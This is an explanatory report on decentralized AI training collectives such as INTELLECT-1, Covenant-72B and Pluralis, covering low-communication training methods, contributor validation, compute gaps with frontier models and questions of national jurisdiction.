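# Decentralized AI Training Collectives and National Jurisdiction

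## What decentralized training collectives are

A decentralized training collective is a group of people and firms that train one artificial intelligence model together by connecting their own computers over the ordinary internet. Most large models come from a single company using data centers it owns or rents. A collective draws its processors from cloud firms, research groups and hobbyists, often in several countries. The first large example, a 2024 model named INTELLECT-1, used machines in five countries on three continents. Some later groups admit anyone with suitable hardware and pay for the work in cryptocurrency. In *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026), an investor in the field, presents such networks as a third competitor beside the United States and China. The comparison is odd because the other two are states, which can pass laws and sign treaties.

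### How training works, and why it usually happens in one place

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets them. During training, a computer reads text in small pieces called tokens (typically a word or part of one), guesses the next token, measures the error, and calculates the small change to each weight that would have reduced it. This set of changes is called the gradient. The computer applies the changes and goes on to the next batch of text. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 such updates. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model. If the developer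 lets the public download the weights, it is an open-weight model.

Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and run it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many operations at once. One GPU is far too small and slow to train a large model. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs.

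With that many chips, communication becomes the hard part. In the standard method, every copy of the model must hold the same weights at every step, so the chips exchange gradients constantly. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the startup Pluralis, chips inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same data center exchange tens. An internet connection carries perhaps a few hundred megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less than the link between servers. Over a home connection, a single exchange of gradients for a model with billions of parameters would take tens of minutes, while a data center finishes a whole training step in under a second. Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek-V3 at typical home upload speeds, without special techniques, would take about 5,000 years.

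Training is also harder when no single party controls all the machines. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and in the standard method one failed chip stalls all the others. Meta could cope because it controlled the whole cluster and kept saved copies of the model and spare machines ready. Collectives use strangers' computers, which come and go without notice. In the 40-day run that Avraham and colleagues describe, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Collectives became practical only once researchers found ways to train with far less communication and to carry on when machines disappear.

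### Distributed and decentralized training

Large companies use some of the same methods for their own purposes, and people often confuse the two. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separate names for them and includes a chart that sorts training runs by how many parties contribute processors and how many places the processors are in.

| | One location | Many locations |
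|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Many parties | No known example | INTELLECT-1 |

Distributed training, in this sense, spreads one run over several distant sites while a single organization coordinates it. Developers do this mainly to get enough electricity. The largest runs already needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and that much power is easier to find in several places than in one. This changes little for the law, since OpenAI is the developer of GPT-4.5 no matter how many buildings it used.

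Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training as training in which the community supplies the processors and no central entity coordinates the run. Their own example, INTELLECT-1, meets only the first condition, because the startup Prime Intellect chose the model's design, assembled its training data and wrote the software. They acknowledge that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralized, although developers had made that a goal. Pluralis had still not reached that goal in July 2026. Avraham and colleagues state that their run "was not decentralized" and depended on particular machines belonging to the company.

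It is clearer to treat the two features separately. Decentralized training then means training one model on computers that belong to many independent parties and communicate over the internet, whether or not anyone is in charge. The party in charge, if there is one, is the coordinator, which chooses the model, data and code and can admit contributors, pause the run or end it. A contributor is a person or firm that supplies processors, and its machines form a node. A run is permissioned if the coordinator must approve each contributor, and permissionless if anyone who meets the technical rules can join. A permissionless run may still have a coordinator, even if its promoters describe it as open.

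### From volunteers to tokens

The idea of pooling strangers' computers is older than large language models. The usual precedent is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates protein movement for drug research. At its peak it had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, according to Kryś and colleagues. Epoch AI puts its peak speed at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. The comparison makes AI collectives look somewhat easier to run than they are, because protein simulations split into pieces that home computers can work on separately for long stretches, whereas the machines in a training run must keep reconciling their versions of a single model.

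Folding@home also ran on goodwill. Long (2024), the founder of Pluralis, argues in the essay *Decentralized Training Looms* that goodwill is not enough. By Long's figures, volunteer computing at its height reached about a hundredth of the capacity that Meta alone planned to buy in 2024. Bitcoin pays the people who run its machines, and in 2022 those machines drew about 17 gigawatts on average, compared with 240 megawatts for Meta's planned chips. Bitcoin's hardware is useless for training models, so the comparison is evidence that payment attracts hardware, but it gives little indication of how many suitable GPUs payment would attract. Still, it explains why so many collectives have adopted cryptocurrency mechanisms.

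A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in identical copies. They follow a common procedure to agree on each new entry, so no single computer can secretly rewrite the record. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that those computers run as written whenever someone sends it the right instruction. A token is a unit that the blockchain records as belonging to an account, and its holder can usually transfer or sell it. Tokens can be used to pay people and to vote. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that decides by token votes and acts through smart contracts, often without registering as a legal entity.

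### The main groups

Prime Intellect raised its first $5.5 million in April 2024 for what *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (Rowe, 2024) described as a platform where researchers could work together. The company's stated aim was open-source artificial general intelligence, and *INTELLECT-1 Release*, its post accompanying the finished model, spoke of keeping AI capabilities from consolidating in a few organizations. The contributors were partners and sponsors, and *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) counts 30 of them, both companies and individuals. At the launch, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT–1* had invited "anyone" to contribute, but a later paper by a rival group classes the run as permissioned. The two accounts are compatible if the company invited the public but decided whom to connect.

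The company has since moved toward a more ordinary business. Epoch AI notes that it trained a later model, INTELLECT-3, centrally. In July 2026 it raised $130 million. The funding statement on the site of Intel Capital, one of the investors, is about selling training tools and computing to corporate customers, and does not list pooled contributions from the public among the company's plans.

Nous Research formed in 2023 to push back against centralized, closed AI (Dina, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, 2026). Its training network, Psyche, uses the Solana blockchain. Nous intends to reward contributors, and cofounder Karan Malhotra described the offer of idle computers "less as a donation but more as a transaction" (SiliconANGLE, *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm*, 2025). In *Democratizing AI*, Nous Research uses "coordinator"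 to mean a smart contract that tracks the state of a run. This is narrower than the sense used above, because somebody still has to choose the admission rules that a program enforces. Nous, too, has turned to business customers, and its $90 million round of October 2026 is for a commercial version of Hermes, a software agent that carries out tasks for its user.

Covenant AI wants anyone to be able to join a training run without approval. It built its system on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose participants supply computing for various AI tasks in separate divisions called subnets. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes the resulting 72-billion-parameter model. Contributors earned rewards for useful work. A validator (a piece of software and the party that runs it) scored their submissions and decided which ones entered the model. At least 70 different participants took part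 over the whole run, and about 17 on average contributed to each update. Hardware limited who could join in practice, since each participant was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, data-center chips well beyond a hobbyist's means. In 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, and its founder disputed the network's central promise that no single entity controls it (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*).

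Pluralis comes closer to the popular picture of home computers working together. Its 2026 run trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs. Long's essay describes the aim as an uncensored, publicly owned competitor to the big model companies. Epoch AI describes the contributors to an earlier Pluralis run as volunteers, but the company hopes eventually to keep a model's value within the network that trained it. Each contributor therefore holds only a slice of the model, so that none can take all of it. Pluralis's own machines saved copies of the slices during the 2026 run, so the company could presumably assemble the whole model.

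Gensyn, which had raised about $43 million according to Kryś and colleagues, works partly on the problem of trust between strangers. It has its own blockchain, and its technical documentation describes tools that make a computation reproducible down to the last bit, so that one party can repeat another's calculation and check whether the answers match. This is useful for a network that pays people it cannot identify, because a dishonest contributor could otherwise submit invented results and collect the reward.

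### Three questions and four cases

When a company trains a model in its own data center, it is usually clear whom a regulator should contact. With a collective, the first question is who is responsible for the training run. It could be the company that coordinates the run, the token holders, the owners of the GPUs, or nobody.

How much this matters depends on the size of the training runs, because a law that applies only to very large models may not cover a small run, whoever is responsible for it. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest completed decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models at the time. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center, which studies alternatives to concentrated AI, found that training of the most capable models was still concentrated.

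The third question is who could make a binding promise about what a collective trains. A government might promise on behalf of the people and machines in its territory, or the collective might find a way to bind itself. Either would need some hold over the run, and the amount of hold available varies a good deal between four cases:

- INTELLECT-1 is a project run by one company, which decided whose computers could take part.
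- Psyche is a project led by a company, Nous Research, that coordinates its runs through smart contracts on a public blockchain.
- Covenant-72B came from an open network that paid its contributors, with a team of named people who designed the run and published the model.
- A network without an operator would keep training with no identifiable person or firm in charge; it remains a hypothetical case, though Pluralis, for one, says that it wants a protocol able to work with no central orchestration.

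## How a model is trained over the internet

The arithmetic behind Epoch AI's 5,000-year figure for DeepSeek-V3 shows how much communication has to shrink before training over the internet becomes practical. The gradient contains one 32-bit number for each of the model's 671 billion parameters. A machine has to send its own gradient and receive the other machines' gradients, which doubles the traffic to about 43 trillion bits per update. Each exchange would take a little over eight days at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, and the run needed about 235,000 updates. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes on the same connection, a model could have at most about 600 million parameters.

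Developers can reduce the total data sent between computers by exchanging it less often, using fewer bits for each number, or leaving out most of the numbers. The largest runs combine these methods.

### Exchanging less often

The basic method for exchanging less often is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced at Google DeepMind. Every contributor starts a round with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training data. It then trains its copy alone for many updates, known as inner steps, after which the copies differ. Each contributor subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result, called the pseudo-gradient, is the accumulated change from all of its inner steps. The contributors average their pseudo-gradients and use the average to update the shared model once, which is called the outer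 step. This step also has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. Everyone then takes the updated model and starts the next round.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight workers and 500 inner steps, which cut communication by a factor of 500. Their main experiment used a model with 150 million parameters and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. DiLoCo reached 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same amount of data and computation. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges raised perplexity by only 2.9% compared with waiting 50. However, the models were small, with at most 400 million parameters. Even with 500 inner steps, the exchanges in Epoch AI's example would take about ten years.

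DiLoCo also reduces the model's quality, because the copies' weights differ for most of each round, and the harm grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI estimated from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one copy to eight does as much harm as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times the computation of a centralized one. That extrapolates far beyond the experiments of Douillard and colleagues, who tried no more than 64 copies.

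INTELLECT-1 was a much larger trial, with a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues chose a cautious 100 inner steps between exchanges, which took about 38 minutes on a node with eight H100 GPUs. Up to 14 nodes took part at once. An exchange typically took 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States, and the machines spent 96% of their time computing. When nodes in Europe and Asia also took part, an exchange took 469 seconds and the share of time spent computing fell to 83%. Nodes joining and leaving caused more trouble. The other nodes had to pause for 30 to 60 minutes while a newcomer downloaded the model, and when four of twelve nodes disappeared at once, the team went back to a saved copy.

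### Making each message smaller

INTELLECT-1 also shrank its messages through quantization, rounding numbers so that they take up fewer bits. The software sorted the values in each pseudo-gradient into 256 bins and sent each value's bin number, which needs 8 bits instead of 32. This fourfold saving, multiplied by the hundredfold saving from DiLoCo, reduced communication by a factor of 400.

Sparsification reduces the data sent further by having each contributor send only the largest changes. Without a correction, a weight whose changes are always small would never be updated. Error feedback prevents this by storing the unsent changes and adding them to the next round's. Suppose three weights need changes of 5, 3 and 1 in every round, and the contributor can send only one number per round. In the first round, it sends the 5 and stores the 3 and the 1. In the second round, the totals are 5,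 6 and 2, so it sends the 6.

SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo's long stretches of separate training with quantization, sparsification and error feedback. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), most of them at Covenant AI or the Quebec research institute Mila, presented it in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. Let θ stand for the shared weights at the start of a round and R for the number of contributors. For each contributor r, a round has four calculations:

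1. Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. Here θᵣ is the contributor's own weights after H inner steps, and Δᵣ is its pseudo-gradient.
2. sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ)). The message sᵣ is what the contributor sends. The term eᵣ is the stored remainder from earlier rounds (zero at the start), and β is the fraction of it that carries over. Top-k keeps the k largest values in each block of weights and sets the others to zero, and Q rounds the survivors to a few bits.
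3. eᵣ′ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ. The new remainder eᵣ′ is everything that did not go into the message, including the rounding error.
4. θ′ = θ − (α/R) Σ sᵣ. The sign Σ adds up the messages of all R contributors, and dividing by R gives their average. The outer learning rate α sets how far the shared weights move toward their new values θ′.

All contributors perform the last calculation on the same messages, so they arrive at the same model. When β is below 1, old remainders gradually fade, so some information is lost.

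The equations contain no separate momentum term, although DiLoCo needs one. Sarfi and colleagues found that removing momentum from DiLoCo raised its loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) from 2.760 to 2.868. Combining momentum directly with sparsification worked badly, however. Their explanation is that the stored remainder already carries earlier rounds forward and so does much the same job. As a test, they gave each copy its own momentum and deleted the largest entries after every exchange, as error feedback does. The loss was 2.761, practically the same as for ordinary DiLoCo. Their main comparison used a model with 512 million parameters and eight copies:

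| Method | Size of one message | Number of exchanges | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |

Multiplying the columns gives about 2.5 terabytes per copy in ordinary training and 2.8 gigabytes with SparseLoCo, which is almost 900 times less for nearly the same result.

Nous Research used a different method for Consilience, the first model on its Psyche network. Consilience's nodes exchange data at every step and rely on compression alone to limit how much they send. Each node keeps a running average of its recent gradients and converts it into a set of waves, using the same mathematical transform as JPEG image files. It sends only the position and sign (plus or minus) of the strongest waves. According to Nous Research, the nodes start the next step before these messages arrive, so slow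 connections need not leave the GPUs idle. Nous planned to train the 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. The version from the first run that Lidin and colleagues later evaluated had been trained on 1.2 trillion.

### Covenant-72B, round by round

Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Covenant AI described in March 2026, was trained with SparseLoCo on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each contributor trained a full copy of the model, split across its eight or more B200 GPUs. Each round began with 30 inner steps, which took 20 minutes. The contributor's software then divided the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and kept the 64 largest in each. Each kept number took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block. This shrank each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of more than 146, and most of the remaining bits recorded positions. The run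 needed about 6,190 exchanges, whereas ordinary training would have needed one for each of its roughly 186,000 steps.

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, which left the GPUs computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1 had needed about eight minutes for a model one-seventh the size. The paper gives assumed connection speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these are hard to reconcile with the 70-second average. At the stated compression, each contributor's message is about 2 gigabytes, and everyone has to download the messages of all the other selected contributors. With 20 contributors, that would take around ten minutes at 500 megabits per second but a little over a minute at 500 mega*bytes* per second, so the speeds may be in the wrong unit. If so, contributors needed connections about eight times faster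 than the paper suggests, well beyond what most homes have.

People also had to adjust the run during training. Midway through, when there were fewer contributors than planned, the team held the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. Later, when progress stalled, the team lowered the outer learning rate α from 1 to 0.65.

### Deciding whose work counts

Because Covenant-72B admitted anyone with the hardware, it needed a way to recognize useless or harmful submissions. Its answer was Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) had introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and tried out on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The validator takes a small sample of text, D, and measures the model's loss L on it before and after applying one contributor's pseudo-gradient:

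LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − bΔᵣ, D)

The factor b keeps the trial step small. A positive score means the submission improved the model's predictions. Scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator can test only a few submissions per round in the time available (five in the 1.2-billion-parameter run). It therefore ranks those few against one another and updates a long-term rating for each contributor, much as a rating system for multiplayer games does.

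A contributor could earn a good score without doing any work by copying someone else's submission. To catch this, the validator assigns each contributor specific data and checks whether its submission improves the model more on that data than on randomly chosen text. Only a submission trained on the assigned data should show this difference. The validator also checks a larger number of contributors with tests that need little compute. It looks at whether each submission arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a few of the contributor's weights match its own. In the original system, failing any of these tests cut the part of a contributor's score that records honest work by a quarter.

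The combined score determines both who gets paid and whose work enters the model. Pay rises faster than the score, so someone with ten GPUs earns more by running them as one strong contributor than as ten weak ones. Covenant-72B also rescaled unusually large submissions so that no contributor could dominate an update.

Gauntlet measures usefulness, and its designers acknowledge that it can miss deliberate sabotage. A contributor could submit work that lowers the loss while trying to influence the model in ways that the sample of text does not reveal. The score also does not depend on who the contributor is or where its machines are, and Gauntlet's first run required no identification. Psyche's designers have tried a different approach, in which several nodes repeat the same work and compare results. However, two GPUs can produce slightly different numbers from the same data, so a mismatch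 is weak evidence of cheating. Nous called a practical version of this check an open problem when it announced Consilience.

In principle, Bittensor lets many validators score the same work and combines their scores. The 2025 version of Gauntlet simplified this by having the validator with the most tokens at stake supply both the list of selected contributors and the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed.

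Each contributor uploads its updates to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a commercial cloud company, rather than sending them over the blockchain, and gives the network the location and access details. The validator and the other contributors download the updates from there. This gives every upload a reliable timestamp, and contributors do not have to connect their machines directly, but the run stops working if the cloud service does.

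Covenant-72B's contributor counts measure different things. An average of 24.4 contributors submitted work in each round, and the validator selected an average of 16.9, with a limit of 20. The surplus was deliberate, so that others could step in when selected contributors dropped out. Work from at least 70 different blockchain identities entered the model during the run. Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as a minimum because an identity can pass to a new owner without changing the count. It is less clearly a minimum for the number of people or firms, since one owner can register several identities.

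### Splitting the model between machines

All of the runs described so far require each contributor to hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis splits the model instead, and its 2026 run divided the layers into seven consecutive stages. A separate program, the trainer, sends a batch of text through one node per stage and then passes the corrections back in reverse order. If a node fails, the trainer uses another from the same stage, and it gives faster nodes more work.

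Splitting the model creates a new communication problem because the nodes must send each other intermediate results for every batch. Snewin gives an example in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* from an earlier run with 7.5 billion parameters. The output of a single layer for one 4,000-token text is 67 megabytes, which takes about 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Sending the output of all 32 layers one after another would take about three minutes, and training requires hundreds of thousands of such passes. DiLoCo does not help because a stage cannot start until it has the previous stage's results.

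Pluralis designs the model so that these results always stay within a small set of possible patterns, which both sides know in advance. The sender can then transmit a short description from which the receiver rebuilds the full result. *Subspace Networks* (2025), the company's paper on the method, reports compression of up to 99% without loss of quality, on connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. At that rate of compression, the 5 seconds in Snewin's example would fall to 0.05. Nodes that hold the same stage also occasionally average a small fraction of their weights in the background.

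The 2026 run reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralized system using H100 GPUs, according to Avraham and colleagues. A single program, the Authorizer, still admitted nodes, checked their software and assigned them to stages. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines the two designs by applying SparseLoCo separately to each stage of a split model, which could allow a contributor to a SparseLoCo run to spread its copy of the model over several smaller machines.

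### Generating answers for others to learn from

INTELLECT-2 required less of its contributors. It began with QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and improved it through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which machines can do without communicating with each other. Contributors generated answers to mathematics and programming problems while a trusted cluster updated the weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster.

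After each update, relay servers sent the 62 gigabytes of new weights to the contributors. This took 14 minutes on average, so contributors were usually working with a version two or more updates old. In preliminary tests on a much smaller model, delays of up to four updates made no visible difference to learning.

Checking contributors' work was also easier than in Covenant-72B. A contributor had to submit a compact record of the model's internal calculations along with each answer. Trusted validators could process the finished answer in one pass and compare their values with that record, which was up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. A formula picked each contributor's problems, so nobody could choose only easy ones. If a submission failed the check, the system removed the node and imposed a financial penalty. Prime Intellect described the run as permissionless, but a central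 program, the orchestrator, had to invite each node after it registered. The company acknowledged that the orchestrator was a potential single point of failure and said it planned to replace it.

### The jobs that stayed central

In all five runs, contributors supplied much or all of the computing power while a small team or a few machines kept other jobs:

- The coordinating team wrote the training code. In Gauntlet's first run, contributors could adapt a standard script to their own equipment, while the Pluralis Authorizer checked that nodes were running the expected software.
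- The same team generally chose the data. Covenant AI prepared the text in advance and hosted it on cloud storage. Nous picked Consilience's collections of web text and code. Prime Intellect changed INTELLECT-1's mix of sources about 80% of the way through and selected the 285,000 problems for INTELLECT-2.
- Validation took several forms. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience admitted only approved contributors, Covenant-72B had the Gauntlet validator, INTELLECT-2 had its trusted validators, and Pluralis had the Authorizer.
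- Storage was the least centralized job in some runs. Newcomers to INTELLECT-1 copied the model from another node, and Consilience's nodes could do the same or download it from Hugging Face, a commercial site for sharing models. Covenant-72B depended on Cloudflare, INTELLECT-2 on its relay servers, and the Pluralis run on a checkpoint service that the company hosted.
- Release stayed with the team, often along with a last stage of training. Prime Intellect refined INTELLECT-1 with tools from another company, Arcee AI, before publishing it. Covenant AI trained the chat version of its model separately from the network and released the weights under the Apache license, which lets anyone use and modify them. Nous planned to publish Consilience both as it emerged from the run and in a more polished version.

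## How far these runs are from the frontier

Cutting communication made INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B possible, but both were small compared with what the leading AI companies were training. The size of the gap depends on the measure. Total training computation matters legally because training thresholds are based on it. The speed of the network at a given moment determines how long a run of a given size would take. The finished model's ability matters most to the people who use or misuse it.

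### Total computation

Two published numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict one token, a computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating the gradient takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The same calculation gives about 2.9 × 10^23 for Consilience (40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens) and 4.8 × 10^23 for Covenant-72B (72 billion, 1.1 trillion). For Pluralis's 2026 run it gives 2.6 × 10^22, whereas Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10^22. An error of 20% hardly matters here, because the gaps between these runs and the frontier are factors of thousands.

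Leading companies seldom publish the numbers needed for the formula, so outsiders must estimate them. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but labels that figure speculative.

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, is a closer match for the collectives' budgets. Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, started the run in September with donated computing and expected to finish pretraining on December 1, according to its *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model has 535 billion parameters but is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only 23 billion of them, and only those count in the formula. With 18 trillion tokens, the planned total is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

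| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Training FLOP | Grok 4's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 (measured) | 16,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,050 |
| Marin (planned) | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 200 |

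A single donation of computing therefore supported a run about five times the size of Covenant-72B. The last column probably understates the present gap, since Grok 4 dates from July 2025. If frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since then, the largest run by December 2026 would be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 10,000 times Covenant-72B.

Promoters tend to advertise parameter counts, which can mislead badly. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes the startup Macrocosmos's training of a 100-billion-parameter model as the largest run over the open internet, to the company's knowledge. Macrocosmos stopped it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. That comes to 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about a hundredth of INTELLECT-1's compute. The company had also rented all 48 GPUs itself, from five data centers in the United States, so a single organization ran the distributed training. The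 run showed that a split model of that size can train at about 65% of data-center speed.

### Speed, and the cost of adding contributors

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the network training Covenant-72B was running at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center at 3 × 10^20. The estimate for the network looks too high. In each round of the run, about 17 contributors each processed 30 batches of 192 texts, each 2,048 tokens long, for a total of 200 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. A round lasted about 21 minutes, so the sustained speed was roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At Epoch's figure the whole run would have taken six days, but 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes take three months. Epoch's estimate may be ten times too large, because its later statement that networks could grow "30-3,000x" fits 9 × 10^16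 much better.

By the lower figure, a frontier data center is more than 4,000 times faster. Covenant-72B's network would have needed over 200 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. Pluralis's network was even slower. Its GPUs had a combined rated speed of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second, and the run used only 24% of that.

Pluralis itself provided some of that speed. It ran the first and last of the model's seven stages on its own machines, which supplied 30% of the pooled computing power, and kept four of its nodes in each of the other stages. On May 19, just before most outside contributors joined, its live dashboard showed the company's share at 92%.

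Each added contributor speeds up a network less than the last, because the copies of the model drift apart. Actual runs have stayed small. Covenant-72B accepted at most 20 contributions per round. Pluralis admitted at most 60 outside nodes at a time, although machines at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and 404 of those never got in. Avraham and colleagues left the model's last stage as the run's bottleneck, because the speed gained from extra copies of it would not have made up for the slower learning. Cruz, whose company sells the rival approach of splitting the model, argues that full-copy designs such as Covenant-72B's reach diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen nodes, but Pluralis's experience suggests that splitting does not remove the problem.

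Decentralized training across few nodes seems to reduce a model's capability only slightly compared with conventional training. Epoch AI converted INTELLECT-1's test results to its own capability index and got a score of about 98. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from the same period that used about as much computation, has a similar score.

### What the finished models can do

The usual evidence for Covenant-72B's quality is its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from school mathematics to law. Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on several models without giving them worked examples:

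| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (school science) | HellaSwag (finishing a description) | WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Covenant-72B | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2 (centralized) | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 2 70B (centralized) | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B's 67.1 is slightly above the 65.6 of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Meta trained its model on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and Covenant AI used a little over half as much computation. But Covenant-72B is four or five points behind on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes, and acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant AI had access to better public datasets than existed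 in 2023, and it finished with a short phase of training on selected text that included instructions, code and mathematics. The result is good evidence that training over the internet did not ruin the model, but weaker evidence that the method works as well as training in a data center. Testing that would require training the same model on the same data both ways.

Consilience shows why a model's ability should not be inferred from FLOP alone. When tested, it had received almost five times as much training computation as INTELLECT-1 but had completed only 6% of its planned training. It scored 24.2 on MMLU, where guessing among four answers gives an average of 25.

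Matching Llama 2 was an achievement for a collective, but Llama 2 was already three years old, and Meta had trained it with about a six-hundredth of the computation used for Grok 4. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026" (*ImportAI 449*). It scored poorly on harder tests. *Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings' model card for a later rival, reports that Covenant-72B scored 30.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answers each, where guessing would score 25. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it scored 20.8. Leading models in 2026 work through long problems step by step and carry out tasks with software, which takes training that Covenant-72B never had. Covenant AI prepared its chat version using only examples without extended reasoning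 and texts of at most 8,192 tokens.

### Whether the gap will close

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, which it put at about 20 times a year, while frontier training grew about 5 times a year. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years. The sum behind that is short. The gap shrinks each year by the ratio of the two growth rates, 20/5 = 4, so

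years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20/5)

For a gap of 1,000, the answer is 5.0 years. Epoch's five and a half years corresponds to a gap of about 2,000, close to the 1,700 between Grok 4 and Consilience. The starting gap makes surprisingly little difference, while the assumed growth of the collectives makes a great deal:

| Gap | Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to catch up |
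|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20× | 5× | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 20× | 5× | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 20× | 5× | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 20× | 4× | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 20× | 6× | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 14× | 5× | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 10× | 5× | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 5× | 5× | never |

The table includes a growth rate of 14 times a year because that rate produces a 600,000-fold increase over five full years. At 20 times a year, the same increase takes about four and a half years. The sixfold efficiency loss that Epoch extrapolated for 10,000 copies would add another 1.3 years to the first row.

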